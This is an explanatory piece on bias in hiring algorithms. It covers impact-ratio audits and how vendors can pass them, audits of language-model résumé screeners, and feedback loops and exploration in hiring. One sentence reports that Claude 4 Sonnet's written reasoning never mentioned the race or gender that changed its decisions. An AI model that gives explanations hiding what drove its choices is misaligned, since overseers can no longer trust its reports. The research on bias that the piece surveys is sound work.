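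These faults matter more when the rule becomes an objective. A regulator applies the rule to decisions an employer has already made, whereas a developer can use it to choose a model. Researchers have written algorithms that search for the most accurate model with an impact ratio of at least 0.8. Raghavan and Kim describe a cruder process used by vendors of hiring software. The vendor builds a model, compares selection rates, removes the inputs that contribute most to any significant gap, and rebuilds the model, repeating these steps until the model passes.

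This can help. In the earlier single-word example, removing the word would have let every qualified applicant through. But the test doesn't show whether an input reflects past prejudice or measures skill, and the process can stop once the ratio is high enough, even if nobody knows what caused the gap.

A model can also pass an impact ratio test while being much less accurate for one group. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are suitable, and the software recommends 40 of each. If it is accurate for men, 36 of the 40 men it recommends might be suitable. If it has no useful information about women, its choices are no better than chance, and about 20 of the 40 women will be suitable. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, but the true positive rate is 72% for men and 40% for women. Employers would then find that the recommended women did worse on average than the men, and might blame the women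 for the software's mistakes.

A vendor can also pass by choosing a cut-off at which selection rates happen to be similar, although the scores still favour one group. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women score above the cut-off, a ratio of exactly 0.8, but most of those women are near the bottom of the list. If a recruiter reads from the top and stops after 30 names, few of them will get an interview.

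The result also depends on the test data, which the vendor usually chooses. Imagine a model that selects 50% of men and 30 of the 100 women in its test data, for a ratio of 0.6. Adding 17 highly qualified women, all of whom the model selects, raises the women's rate to 47 out of 117 and the ratio to just over 0.8. The model hasn't changed, so real applicants will fare no better. A vendor that relies on significance tests could instead use a smaller dataset, which is less likely to show a significant gap. An honest vendor can be misled too, because a model that passes with applicants in New York may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. Pooling vacancies can also hide a low ratio for one position.

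When a sourcing tool searches a platform and suggests ten people to a recruiter, nobody has applied, so it isn't clear whom to count when calculating selection rates. The rates depend on whether the vendor counts everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or only those with certain qualifications.

Raghavan and Kim would still keep comparisons of selection rates. These comparisons don't use labels, so they can reveal a disadvantage that a model has copied from prejudiced managers. They also give vendors a reason to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity.

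Raghavan and Kim propose that vendors also report how accurate a model is overall, how accurate it is for each group, and whether the same score means the same thing across groups. A vendor can calculate these figures before deployment from the outcomes in its historical data. The reports would reveal the problem with the software that chose women by lottery. They would not reveal biased labels, and a vendor can't equalise every measure at once when base rates differ, so the measures are more useful as disclosures than as targets. Raghavan and Kim also argue that passing an audit should not protect a firm from later legal challenges, because that protection would give firms an incentive to choose test data that let them pass.

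## Where do language models that screen applicants get their biases?

An employer that screens résumés with a general language model, like those behind chatbots, usually doesn't know which records the model learned from, unlike a vendor that tunes its own screener until it passes a test. The model's developer trained it in two phases, neither of which needs to include any hiring decisions.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Along with grammar and facts, it picks up associations, such as which first names tend to appear near which jobs. The resulting base model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant that behaves as its developer wants, often in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation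 trains it on pairs of answers, one marked as better, to make answers like the better one more likely. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers, such as solutions to maths problems, and rewards the correct ones.

The employer adds only a prompt containing instructions, a job description and a résumé. It doesn't choose a target variable or provide labels, so its past prejudices don't enter the model through training. But an employer with a perfectly fair record can still end up with a biased screener, and correcting its own files won't remove that bias.

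### Changing only the name

Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so they test its behaviour with pairs of résumés that differ only in a signal of identity, as in Isley and colleagues' swap test. In résumés, this signal is usually the name. Economists developed this method by sending fictitious applications to real employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) copied an experiment in which about 83,000 such applications to 108 large US firms had shown a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of white names.

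Gao and colleagues took 6,006 advertisements for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of applicant profiles for each, with a distinctively Black name on one profile in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. They asked 14 models whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, selected only the applicant with the white name in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by between 0.4 and 3 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested on gender favoured women.

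Because the pair differs only in the name, the name must have caused the gap. But the test can't show which phase of training made the model respond to the name. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in post-training, but the models also differ in their pre-training data and size.

### Ten models before and after post-training

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) separated the two training phases by testing ten models in both their base and post-trained versions. Each model came from a different provider, including Google, Alibaba, IBM and Mistral, and had 14 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All were open models because the test requires a public base version.

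In each trial, the researchers gave the model a vacancy and two applicants' profiles and asked which applicant to interview. They assembled realistic job titles, skills and degrees from data on online vacancies and career profiles. They created ten pairs of applicants for each of 76 occupations in which most jobs require a bachelor's degree. For each pair, they made eight versions of one profile, varying the name to suggest a Black or white man or woman and the graduation year to imply an age of 22–35 or 45–58. They ran each version 20 times, listing the altered profile first in half the runs because models can favour a position in a list. This required 76 × 10 × 8 × 20, or 121,600, calls for each version of each model.

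A variant's callback rate is the share of its 20 runs in which the model chose the rewritten profile. The researchers estimated how this rate changed with race, gender and age, controlling for occupation and for how closely each applicant's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy. The first three rows of the table come from their estimates for all ten models combined.

| | Base models | Post-trained models |
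|---|---|---|
| Older applicants' callback rate, compared with younger | −2.1 points | −5.7 points |
| Black applicants', compared with white | −0.3 points | +1.2 points |
| Women's, compared with men's | +2.0 points | +3.1 points |
| Variation in callbacks explained by match with the vacancy | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| Variation explained by race, gender and age | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Profiles that at least nine of ten models reject | 5.6% | 17.3% |
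| Range of that share across the eight variants | 2.9–8.3% | 12.2–21.7% |

Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants who matched the vacancy, but it lowered older applicants' callback rate by a further 3.6 points. The age gap widened in eight of the ten models, most in IBM's Granite 4, from zero to 10 points. It narrowed slightly in Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5. Five of the base models already put older applicants at a statistically significant disadvantage, so Bone and colleagues slightly overstate the finding when they call this a new and uniform bias.

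The shifts for race and gender were smaller and less consistent. Nearly all of the change on race came from two models whose base versions had penalised Black applicants by about 7 points. Without one outlier, the shift towards women falls from 1.1 points to 0.5.

Some of the growth in the age gap may be a side effect of better selection. A base model that chooses almost at random can't favour anyone much for their skills or their age. Averaged across the ten models, the weight on matching skills rose about 2.3 times after post-training and the age penalty about 2.6 times, roughly as expected if post-training mostly made the models more decisive. Older applicants lose interviews either way, but the cause matters to a developer who wants to remove the age penalty and keep the better selection.

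Olmo's developer publishes a copy of the model after each training stage, so the age gap can be measured at each one. The gap was 5.1 points in the base model, 10.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 9.4 after direct preference optimisation and 9.3 in the final model. Supervised fine-tuning therefore appears to have caused the whole increase. It also produced the largest improvement in matching applicants to vacancies. This evidence comes from a single model and doesn't show which of the example answers were responsible.

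### Rejected by nearly every model

If employers use different models, an applicant whom one model rejects may still succeed elsewhere. Systemic rejection means that every employer or model that assesses a person rejects them. Bone and colleagues use a slightly looser measure, which counts a profile as excluded if at least nine of the ten models choose it in fewer than half of their runs.

Ten models that each chose between two applicants at random would exclude about 1% of profiles, while ten that always agreed would exclude about half, because one applicant in each pair has to lose. The rise from 5.6% to 17.3% therefore mainly reflects greater agreement between models, mostly about qualifications. With race, gender and age averaged out, the average correlation between two models' decisions rose by 0.38, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by 0.09.

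Agreement about who is best qualified isn't discrimination, though it hurts applicants who are regularly second best. But the eight variants have the same qualifications, so qualifications can't explain why post-trained models excluded 20.1% of the older variants and 14.5% of the younger ones.

These percentages don't estimate how many people would be shut out of work, because all ten models compared the same two applicants, whereas a real applicant faces different rivals at each employer. The percentages also depend on the question asked. When the researchers asked the models to rate a single applicant from 1 to 10, post-trained models excluded between 47% and 55% of each group. Post-training still lowered older applicants' ratings by 0.075 of a point, so the evidence is stronger for the direction of the age effect than for the size of the exclusion rate. Finding out whether hiring systems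 in use agree this closely would require different evidence.

### Why audits of race and gender disagree

A second comparison of base and post-trained models, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), found much larger race and gender effects. It tested 29 models on 177 occupations, and each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. A 13% advantage means that a woman is chosen over an equally qualified man about 53 times in 100.

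In ten matched pairs of models, post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the disability penalty 2.5 times as large. It also multiplied the weights on qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5. The disability penalty therefore shrank relative to those weights, even though disabled candidates' chances became worse.

The two studies may have reached different results because they signalled identity differently. Bone and colleagues used names, while Wang and colleagues inserted text stating each candidate's gender, race and disability status. If post-training teaches models to be careful or generous when a text mentions race or gender, an explicit statement should have more effect than a name. Neither study compared the two signals, so this explanation is a guess.

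Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the disability penalty in the post-training data of Olmo, the only model family they tested with fully open data. Of 110,295 examples about safety, 4.6% mentioned disability, 5.1% race and 5.8% gender. The gap was wider among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. This is consistent with the penalty, but nobody retrained the model with more examples arguing for disabled people's equal standing to see whether the penalty disappeared.

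Other audits have found disadvantages for Black applicants. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes two of them. In the first, An and colleagues (2025) found that models including GPT-4o gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women across more than 360,000 résumés. A test that averages over men and women could miss this. In the second, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that models favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons. They tested embedding models, which measure how similar a résumé is to a job advertisement rather than answering questions, so the post-training that shapes a chatbot's answers may not have influenced the results.

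The rest of the prompt can matter as much as the applicant's name. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias when they gave models a short prompt with an instruction not to discriminate. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers page, the gap in interview rates for Mistral's model grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates, despite the instruction. Three leading commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The researchers suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's description caused the gap, but deleting them made little difference.

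The direction of a model's gender bias can even depend on the question it is asked. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, yet most of them offered women less pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pay gap with 2,484 résumés and five models, which estimated salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. One possible reason is that models answer a salary question by predicting what the labour market pays, and men do earn more there, but answer a hiring question by making a recommendation.

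Part of the gap that Keita and colleagues found came from wording. Their male versions included words like "decisive" and their female versions words like "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women. When the researchers used identical descriptions and changed only the name, title and pronouns, three of four models acting as a regular recruiter still gave the male version a higher estimate, but only one of four did when acting as a senior expert.

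In Wang and colleagues' results, the advantage for women was larger in better-paid occupations, so Gao and colleagues' sample of entry-level jobs should show a smaller advantage. The form of the answer also affects whether a preference shows. A model that judges each candidate separately can answer "yes" to both and show no gap, but if it has to choose one, even a slight preference can determine which candidate it picks.

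Because so many things influence bias in language models, no single figure can describe how biased they are. An employer learns little from an audit of the same model with a different prompt, so it has to test the exact version and instructions it intends to use, on the jobs it intends to fill.

### Associations behind neutral answers

Post-training seems to change how a model uses its associations more than it removes them. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared base and post-trained models from three families and found that the parts of the network that produce stereotyped preferences stayed largely the same. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) prompted models to write about workers of unspecified gender. The odds that a model made the worker a woman were 2.3 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning and 3.1 times after the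 last stage of post-training. But the base model's stereotypes about which occupations are male or female persisted.

A model can therefore pass a direct test, such as whether it agrees with a prejudiced statement, and still hold the association. Researchers look for these implicit associations with the Word Association Test, which asks a model to assign each word on a list to one of two groups. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains the scoring. For career and family words, and a man's and a woman's name, it is:

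score = share of career words given to the man + share of family words given to the woman − 1

A model that assigns eight of ten career words to the man and seven of ten family words to the woman scores 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no stereotype, and 1 means that the model assigns every word according to the stereotype.

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models with little bias on explicit tests showed consistent stereotypes on its test of implicit bias. The models also tended to make decisions that disadvantaged marginalised groups, and among decisions involving race, the bias was strongest in hiring.

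Post-training can reduce a model's explicit bias while increasing its implicit bias. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that post-training cut one measure of explicit bias against Black people in Llama 3 70B from 49.6% to 8.1%, but made the model more likely to link the word "black" with guilt and weapons. The researchers argue that when "black" and "white" could mean either races or colours, the post-trained model treats them as colours, so what it learned about avoiding racism has no effect.

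There is a similar contrast for age. In *BiasLab* (2026), all ten models tested rejected the statement that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers, and nine leaned towards older workers overall. The post-trained models that Bone and colleagues tested all favoured younger applicants when they had to choose. The two studies used different sets of models, but an employer relying on a model's stated views about age could be badly misled.

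An implicit association does not prove that a model's decisions are biased. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight models to guess the social status of people with various Chilean surnames and, separately, to score matched candidates with those surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash put the probability of high status 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, yet gave the candidates practically the same scores. Across the models, the strength of a model's association did not reliably predict how biased its decisions were, although eight models are too few to rule out a link.

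The candidates' profiles may partly explain the difference from the earlier findings. Real hiring is often vague, but Abdullah X gave the models four kinds of relevant evidence and, in the main test, explicit weights for each, which left little room for stereotypes to affect the decision.

A model's explanation of its decision is not a reliable check either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

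### What a matched test leaves out

Like the swap test, a matched résumé test can miss bias from other parts of an application, such as where people studied or how they express themselves. Karvonen and Marks removed names and added an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. The choice of college alone changed interview rates. The gap shrank when they edited the models' internal activity to neutralise information about race, which suggests that the models had been using the college as a proxy for race.

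*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) examined how two language models scored interview transcripts from 100 Indian and 100 British job seekers. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region had no significant effect on the scores. But the Indian transcripts scored lower than the British ones even without names, and differences in vocabulary and sentence length didn't fully explain the gap. It isn't clear how much of the gap is bias, because the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23 at one university and many of the British ones were older. The interviews were also transcribed automatically, which may have introduced more mistakes for Indian accents.

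*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested nine general language models on about 10,000 real applications from 2023–2024 with personal details removed. Each model's lowest impact ratio by race (a group's pass rate divided by that of the group with the highest pass rate) was between 0.64 and 0.81. GPT-4o passed 77% of Asian, 69% of white, 66% of Black and 59% of Native American applicants. The study did not match applicants by qualifications, so these differences could reflect bias, unequal qualifications or both.

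Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for the hiring software company Eightfold, found that the company's own model was both fairer and more accurate than the general ones. The model's lowest ratio by race was 0.957. They measured accuracy by whether applicants had reached an interview or received an offer. If recruiters saw Eightfold's scores when making those decisions, the comparison would favour its model.

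A model can also treat groups unequally when the average gap between them is close to zero. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash discriminated very little on average between freelancers with European and Arabic names, or between men and women. But the model weighted the same qualifications differently depending on the group, so a company whose applicants are mostly junior could see a gap that doesn't appear in the average.

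Finally, matched tests measure only the model's answer, not how far a recruiter would follow it or who would have applied. They also treat each decision separately, so they can't detect a preference for résumés that a language model wrote, or a bias that develops as a system makes one decision after another.

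## How do a system's own decisions distort what it learns next?

An employer's performance records cover only the people it hired. Researchers call such records selective labels, because earlier decisions determine who gets a label. The records can become lopsided once a system starts choosing who appears in them, even with accurate labels, a sensible target variable and plenty of early data on every group.

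If a system overrates a group, the employer hires more of its members and sees how they perform, so the next version of the system corrects the mistake by scoring the group lower. But if the system underrates a group, the employer hires few or none of its members and gets little evidence that could raise their scores. Through this feedback loop, one piece of bad luck can put a group at a lasting disadvantage.

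### One hire from each group

Suppose people in groups A and B each have a 60% chance of succeeding in a job. An employer tries one person from each group. From then on, its software always picks from the group with the higher success rate so far.

| First hire from A | First hire from B | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | 24% | The employer never hires from B again |
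| Fails | Succeeds | 24% | The employer never hires from A again |
| Fails | Fails | 16% | The first group to have a success gets every later job |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 36% | The employer switches groups as their records change |

In 48% of runs, the first two outcomes differ and one group is never hired again. If A's first hire succeeds and B's fails, A's success rate will fall from 100% towards 60% as the employer hires more people, but it can't reach zero. B's rate stays at zero because the employer hires nobody else from B. When both first hires fail, the same thing happens a little later, so at least 64% of runs end with one group permanently shut out. In the remaining runs, the employer can also stop hiring from either group later.

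The employer would see no sign of a mistake in its results. Its records would show a success rate of about 60% for A, based on perhaps hundreds of people, and 0% for B, based on one. The employer loses nothing by hiring only from A, because B's members would have done equally well. If B's true success rate were 70%, the first two outcomes would still exclude B in 18% of runs (0.6 × 0.3). The employer would then have ten fewer successes in every 100 hires without knowing it.

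In this example, one group gets a worse start by chance, and the hiring rule turns that random error into a permanent structural disadvantage.

A and B are equally likely to lose, but a group with fewer past hires is more likely to lose than a larger one. If the true success rate is 60%, a group with five past hires will have a recorded success rate of 40% or lower about 32% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for a group with 50. A small group is also more likely to have an unusually good record by luck, but the employer would then hire more of its members and discover their true success rate. An unusually bad record lasts longer because the employer hires fewer of the group's members and so collects less evidence that would correct it.

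The usual remedy is exploration, which means choosing an uncertain option to learn about it, even though a familiar one looks better now. Its opposite, exploitation, means choosing whatever looks best on the evidence so far. If the employer filled one job in ten from a group chosen at random, about five of the next 100 jobs would go to B, and B's record would start to recover. If B's true success rate were only 40%, the employer would lose about one success by making those five hires. Researchers call this trade-off a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds.

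### Patrols and departing users

Software that decides where police patrol can create a similar loop, except that the harm falls on the neighbourhoods it chooses. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove why such software can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rates.

Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, and each patrol records one incident wherever it goes. Old records list 60 incidents in the north and 40 in the south. If the software sends all ten daily patrols to the area with more recorded incidents, after 30 days the records will list 360 in the north and 40 in the south, raising the north's share from 60% to 90%. If residents of each area also report five incidents a day, the totals will be 510 and 190, and the north's share will be 73%.

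Ensign and colleagues similarly found that, in their model, incidents reported by residents weaken the loop but can't remove it. They also found a way to change the data entering the software so that it learns the true crime rates, without altering the software itself.

A system can also lose data because people stop using it. The lopsided model in the section on metrics was 95% accurate for 900 people in group A and 60% accurate for 100 people in group B. If everyone who experiences a mistake leaves, 855 people remain in group A and 60 in group B after one round, so group B's share falls from 10% to 6.6%. After another round it is 4.2%. Training that minimises average error will therefore give group B less and less weight. The model's overall accuracy rises from 91.5% to 92.7% and then 93.5% because the people it served badly have left, although it hasn't improved for anyone.

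In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto and colleagues studied this kind of decline when nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, so a developer cannot check each group's error rate. They also cite work showing that enforcing a fixed fairness rule does not ensure fairness over time.

Neither paper is about hiring, and the speed of each loop depends on assumptions about how police or users behave. But a similar loop could arise in hiring if people from one group hear that an employer never interviews anyone like them. Fewer may then apply, leaving the employer with even less evidence about them.

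### A hiring game with four invented groups

A language model can enter a feedback loop without retraining. If its prompt includes its earlier decisions and their results, as an AI agent's memory might, it can learn from them.

Psychologists had already studied this problem in people. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) found that one arbitrary but rewarding enough encounter can discourage people from trying alternatives that would be just as good or better. They designed a hiring game for a follow-up study, *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, which argues that even an optimal decision-maker can form false impressions of groups this way.

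Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the game to language models in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, and presented the results at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2026. The player is a consultant who recommends people for jobs in the fictional Toma City. The city's residents belong to four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, each from a different village. In each of 40 rounds, the player sees one vacancy and four applicants, one from each group, and knows only which group each applicant belongs to. After choosing one, the player learns whether that person was a good fit. A good fit earns one point and a bad fit earns none, and the aim is to earn as many points as possible.

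The 20 jobs fall into four classes, based on how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors and teachers are high in both, lawyers and bankers are high only in competence, childcare aides and receptionists are high only in warmth, and janitors and dishwashers are low in both. Unknown to the player, every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, so every strategy has the same expected score of 36 points.

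### Measuring how far a player separates the groups

Wu and colleagues' main measure is the stratification index, which shows how far a player concentrates each group in particular classes of job. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. If *p* is the share of a group's hires that went to one class of job, then:

entropy = −(the sum, over the four classes, of *p* × log₂ *p*)

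stratification index = 2 − the groups' average entropy

A group's entropy is 2 if it is spread evenly over all four classes, 1 if it is divided equally between two, and 0 if it is confined to one. Suppose all the Tufa hires are in the doctors' class and all the Aima hires in the lawyers' class, while the Reku and Weki hires are each divided equally between the other two classes. The average entropy is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, so the index is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The index is 2 when each group has a class of job to itself. Wu and colleagues averaged the index over 30 games for each model and type of prompt.

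| Who chose | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before answering | 0.89 |
| Frontier models, average | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, which rarely divide evenly among four classes. The frontier models were the most advanced in each family tested, and they date from 2025 or earlier.

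The index measures segregation between kinds of job rather than exclusion from work. A player who hired Tufas for all 40 vacancies would score 0, because the only group with jobs would be spread evenly across the classes. The index would therefore not detect the outcome of the two-group example, in which one group gets every job.

Within each model family, newer and larger models separated the groups more. When answering directly, Claude Sonnet 4 had an index more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku. Models that did better on BBQ, a widely used test for stereotypes that relies on single questions, tended to do worse in the game. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw more precise conclusions from past results, while a weaker model may choose more or less at random and so distribute jobs more evenly across the groups.

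*AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026), a news report on the study, explains the mechanism with a player who hires a Tufa as a doctor, sees the person fail and avoids hiring another Tufa. With a 90% success rate, though, an early success is more common than an early failure. If a player kept hiring from the first group they tried in a class of job until someone failed, that group would fill all ten vacancies in the class 39% of the time (0.9⁹). The other three groups would be passed over without having failed, because the player would never have tried them in that class of job.

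### Did the models bring these biases with them?

The patterns mostly developed during the game and varied from one game to the next. Tufas, for example, might be doctors in one game and janitors in another. If the models had associated the group names with something in their training data, the same groups should have ended up in the same jobs in every game. Wu and colleagues measured the variation with another index, which compares a group's jobs in one game with its jobs in another and is higher when the pattern varies more. It averaged 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people.

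Results for real groups support this. When the researchers changed the groups to white, Black, Hispanic and Asian, and used jobs that Americans stereotypically associate with them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still separated the groups, with stratification indexes between 1.21 and 1.52, but the index of variation fell to between 0.14 and 0.30. The models were mostly repeating associations they already had, like those in the previous section, rather than forming new ones.

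Wu and colleagues also gave the models single vacancies with no history, 20 times for each job, and combined the 400 choices. The stratification index for these choices ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. They conclude that the models had no built-in associations between the invented groups and types of job, because the index was below the 0.25 for random assignment. But 0.25 is too high a threshold here because it comes from games with 40 choices. With 400 choices, chance alone would give an index of only about 0.02.

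Some models therefore probably started with slight leanings. When answering directly, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest figure (0.23) and the least variation between games (0.30). But its index in the full game was 1.79, so most of the separation developed during play.

A pattern that varies between games could come from a model learning from results, or from a model making an arbitrary choice and repeating it whatever happens. In another test, the researchers cut everyone's chance of success to 10%, and the models generally separated the groups less. A model that ignored results would have behaved the same way at both success rates, so the results must have influenced the choices.

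### Remedies that left the goal alone

Asking the models to reason before answering reduced the stratification index for most frontier models, but the reduction was often not statistically significant. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, made no significant difference for three of the four models tested. The fourth, Qwen 2.5 72B, still had an index of 0.91. Choosing words more randomly evidently doesn't make a model try each group systematically.

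The problem also appeared in other scenarios. Models assigning refugees to Canadian cities, with no points to earn, had an average index of 1.13, and models assigning conscripts to military camps averaged 1.26. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.11 and 1.42 when they acted as simple agents, using a software tool to make each assignment.

Lower success rates helped, but an employer can't make its jobs harder just to encourage exploration. The benefit also didn't fully carry over to more realistic rates. When asked what percentage of people could succeed in each job, GPT-4o gave answers from 6% to 87%. With these as the success rates, its index was 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned first. When every rate was 10%, its index was near that of random assignment.

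Telling models to be fair, reminding them of values such as equality or describing the city as valuing diversity sometimes helped, but much less than changing the goal. An instruction to be fair doesn't specify which choice is fair when four applicants differ only by group. A model could treat it as fair to choose whoever seems most likely to succeed, which is the rule that causes the problem.

More information about the applicants had a larger effect. In the refugee version, adding each person's age lowered the index by 0.43 on average, adding education lowered it by 0.59 and adding both lowered it by 0.70. Even adding both hair colour and tattoo shape, which have little obvious bearing on settling in a new city, lowered it by 0.42. Wu and colleagues suggest that extra details give a model other ways to explain why one person succeeded and another failed.

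This is encouraging for real hiring, where a résumé contains far more than a group name. However, the index measured only separation by ethnic group. A model that stopped sorting people by ethnicity might have begun sorting them by age instead, and the index would not have shown it.

### Paying for variety

The most effective change was a bonus for variety. The prompt told the model that the mayor would pay extra for varied hiring, and that the bonus would shrink each time the model chose someone from a group it had already hired for that kind of job. For each hire:

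bonus = 1/(1 + the number of earlier hires from that group in that class of job)

The first Tufa hired in the doctors' class earns a bonus of 1, the second earns 1/2 and the third 1/3. A player who has already hired two Tufas there can expect 0.9 + 0.33 = 1.23 points from a third, but 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 points from a first Reku. Over a whole game, a player who gives each class of job to a single group earns about 11.7 bonus points, while one who rotates among the groups earns about 26.7.

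With the bonus, every model except Gemini had a lower index than both random assignment and people playing for the same bonus. A model can score lower than random assignment because deliberate rotation spreads ten jobs more evenly than chance does.

In the original game, repeating a successful choice was as good as any other strategy, so the models had nothing to gain from trying another group. The bonus made an even spread the best strategy. The models pursued this new goal because they were already good at pursuing measurable ones.

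The bonus mainly rewards distributing jobs evenly among the groups, not learning about them. It rewards variety no matter how much the player already knows. An employer who used it with real protected groups would be rewarding choices based on race or sex, which could count as disparate treatment.

The bonus can also reduce the number of successful hires if groups really do differ. When Wu and colleagues set up a version in which each group was secretly best suited to one class of job, the bonus lowered success rates by discouraging correct matches. They note that an employer may not know in advance whether groups differ.

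How much the bonus reduces successes depends on what the model would otherwise have learned. In another version, each group had a 90% chance of success in its best class of job and 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. Perfect matching would produce an average of 36 successes in 40 rounds, and an even spread would produce 33. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash afterwards which group was best at a job, the models were right only 26.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. They named the worst group 23.3% of the time. Hiring according to those answers would succeed about 83% of the time, barely more than the 82.5% from an even spread, so the models had learned almost nothing useful for the bonus to override.

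Wu and colleagues take these wrong answers as a sign that the models explored too little. They may have, but 40 rounds are also too few for the task. There are 16 combinations of group and job class, so even a player who tried them all equally would see each one only two or three times. Doubling the game to 80 rounds didn't improve the answers, but it would still give that player only five results per combination, too few to reliably distinguish a 90% chance from a 75% one. The experiment is stronger evidence that models act on impressions based on little evidence than that a better player could have found the right answers.

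### From the game to a real employer

In the game, the player learns the result of each hire immediately. A company may wait months or years to find out whether someone is good at the job, and by then it may have changed its software or the job itself. Slow feedback gives a model fewer results to overinterpret. But a small employer might make only 40 hires in several years, so its software could have as little evidence as the models in the game.

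The experiment applies best to systems that can use past results. If an employer sends each résumé to a language model in a separate conversation, the model can't learn from its earlier choices. It could if the employer used an agent that kept notes on previous hires, or put examples of successful employees in the prompt. The experiment also used invented groups and almost no information about individuals, so although it shows that the mechanism can operate in language models, it gives little idea of how large the effect would be in a company.

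### Giving uncertain applicants an interview

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, examined the same trade-off using records of 88,666 real job applications to a large US company between January 2016 and April 2019. The jobs were in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters read the applications and rejected 95% of them without an interview. About 10% of the people interviewed were hired. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applications but under 5% of hires.

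The researchers built two algorithms to choose whom to interview. Both estimate the chance that an applicant would be hired if interviewed, and both update their training data with the results of the interviews they choose. The supervised algorithm picks the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploring algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of being hired + bonus for uncertainty

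Researchers call this method an upper confidence bound because the score is an optimistic estimate of how good the applicant might be. A simplified version uses one standard error as the bonus. Suppose the company has hired 12% of the 400 people it interviewed with a familiar background and 10% of the 20 it interviewed with an unusual one. The standard errors are 1.6 and 6.7 percentage points, so the scores are 13.6% and 16.7%. The exploring algorithm would therefore choose the unusual background, while the supervised algorithm would choose the familiar one.

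This bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates, unlike the variety bonus in the hiring game, which did not depend on the evidence. If the company interviews another 100 people with the unusual background and hires ten, the estimate stays at 10% but the standard error falls to 2.7 points. The score is then 12.7%, so the algorithm goes back to the familiar background. If the company instead hires 15 of the 100, the score rises to about 17% and the algorithm keeps choosing people with the unusual background.

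The choices that the recruiters and the two algorithms made had the following results.

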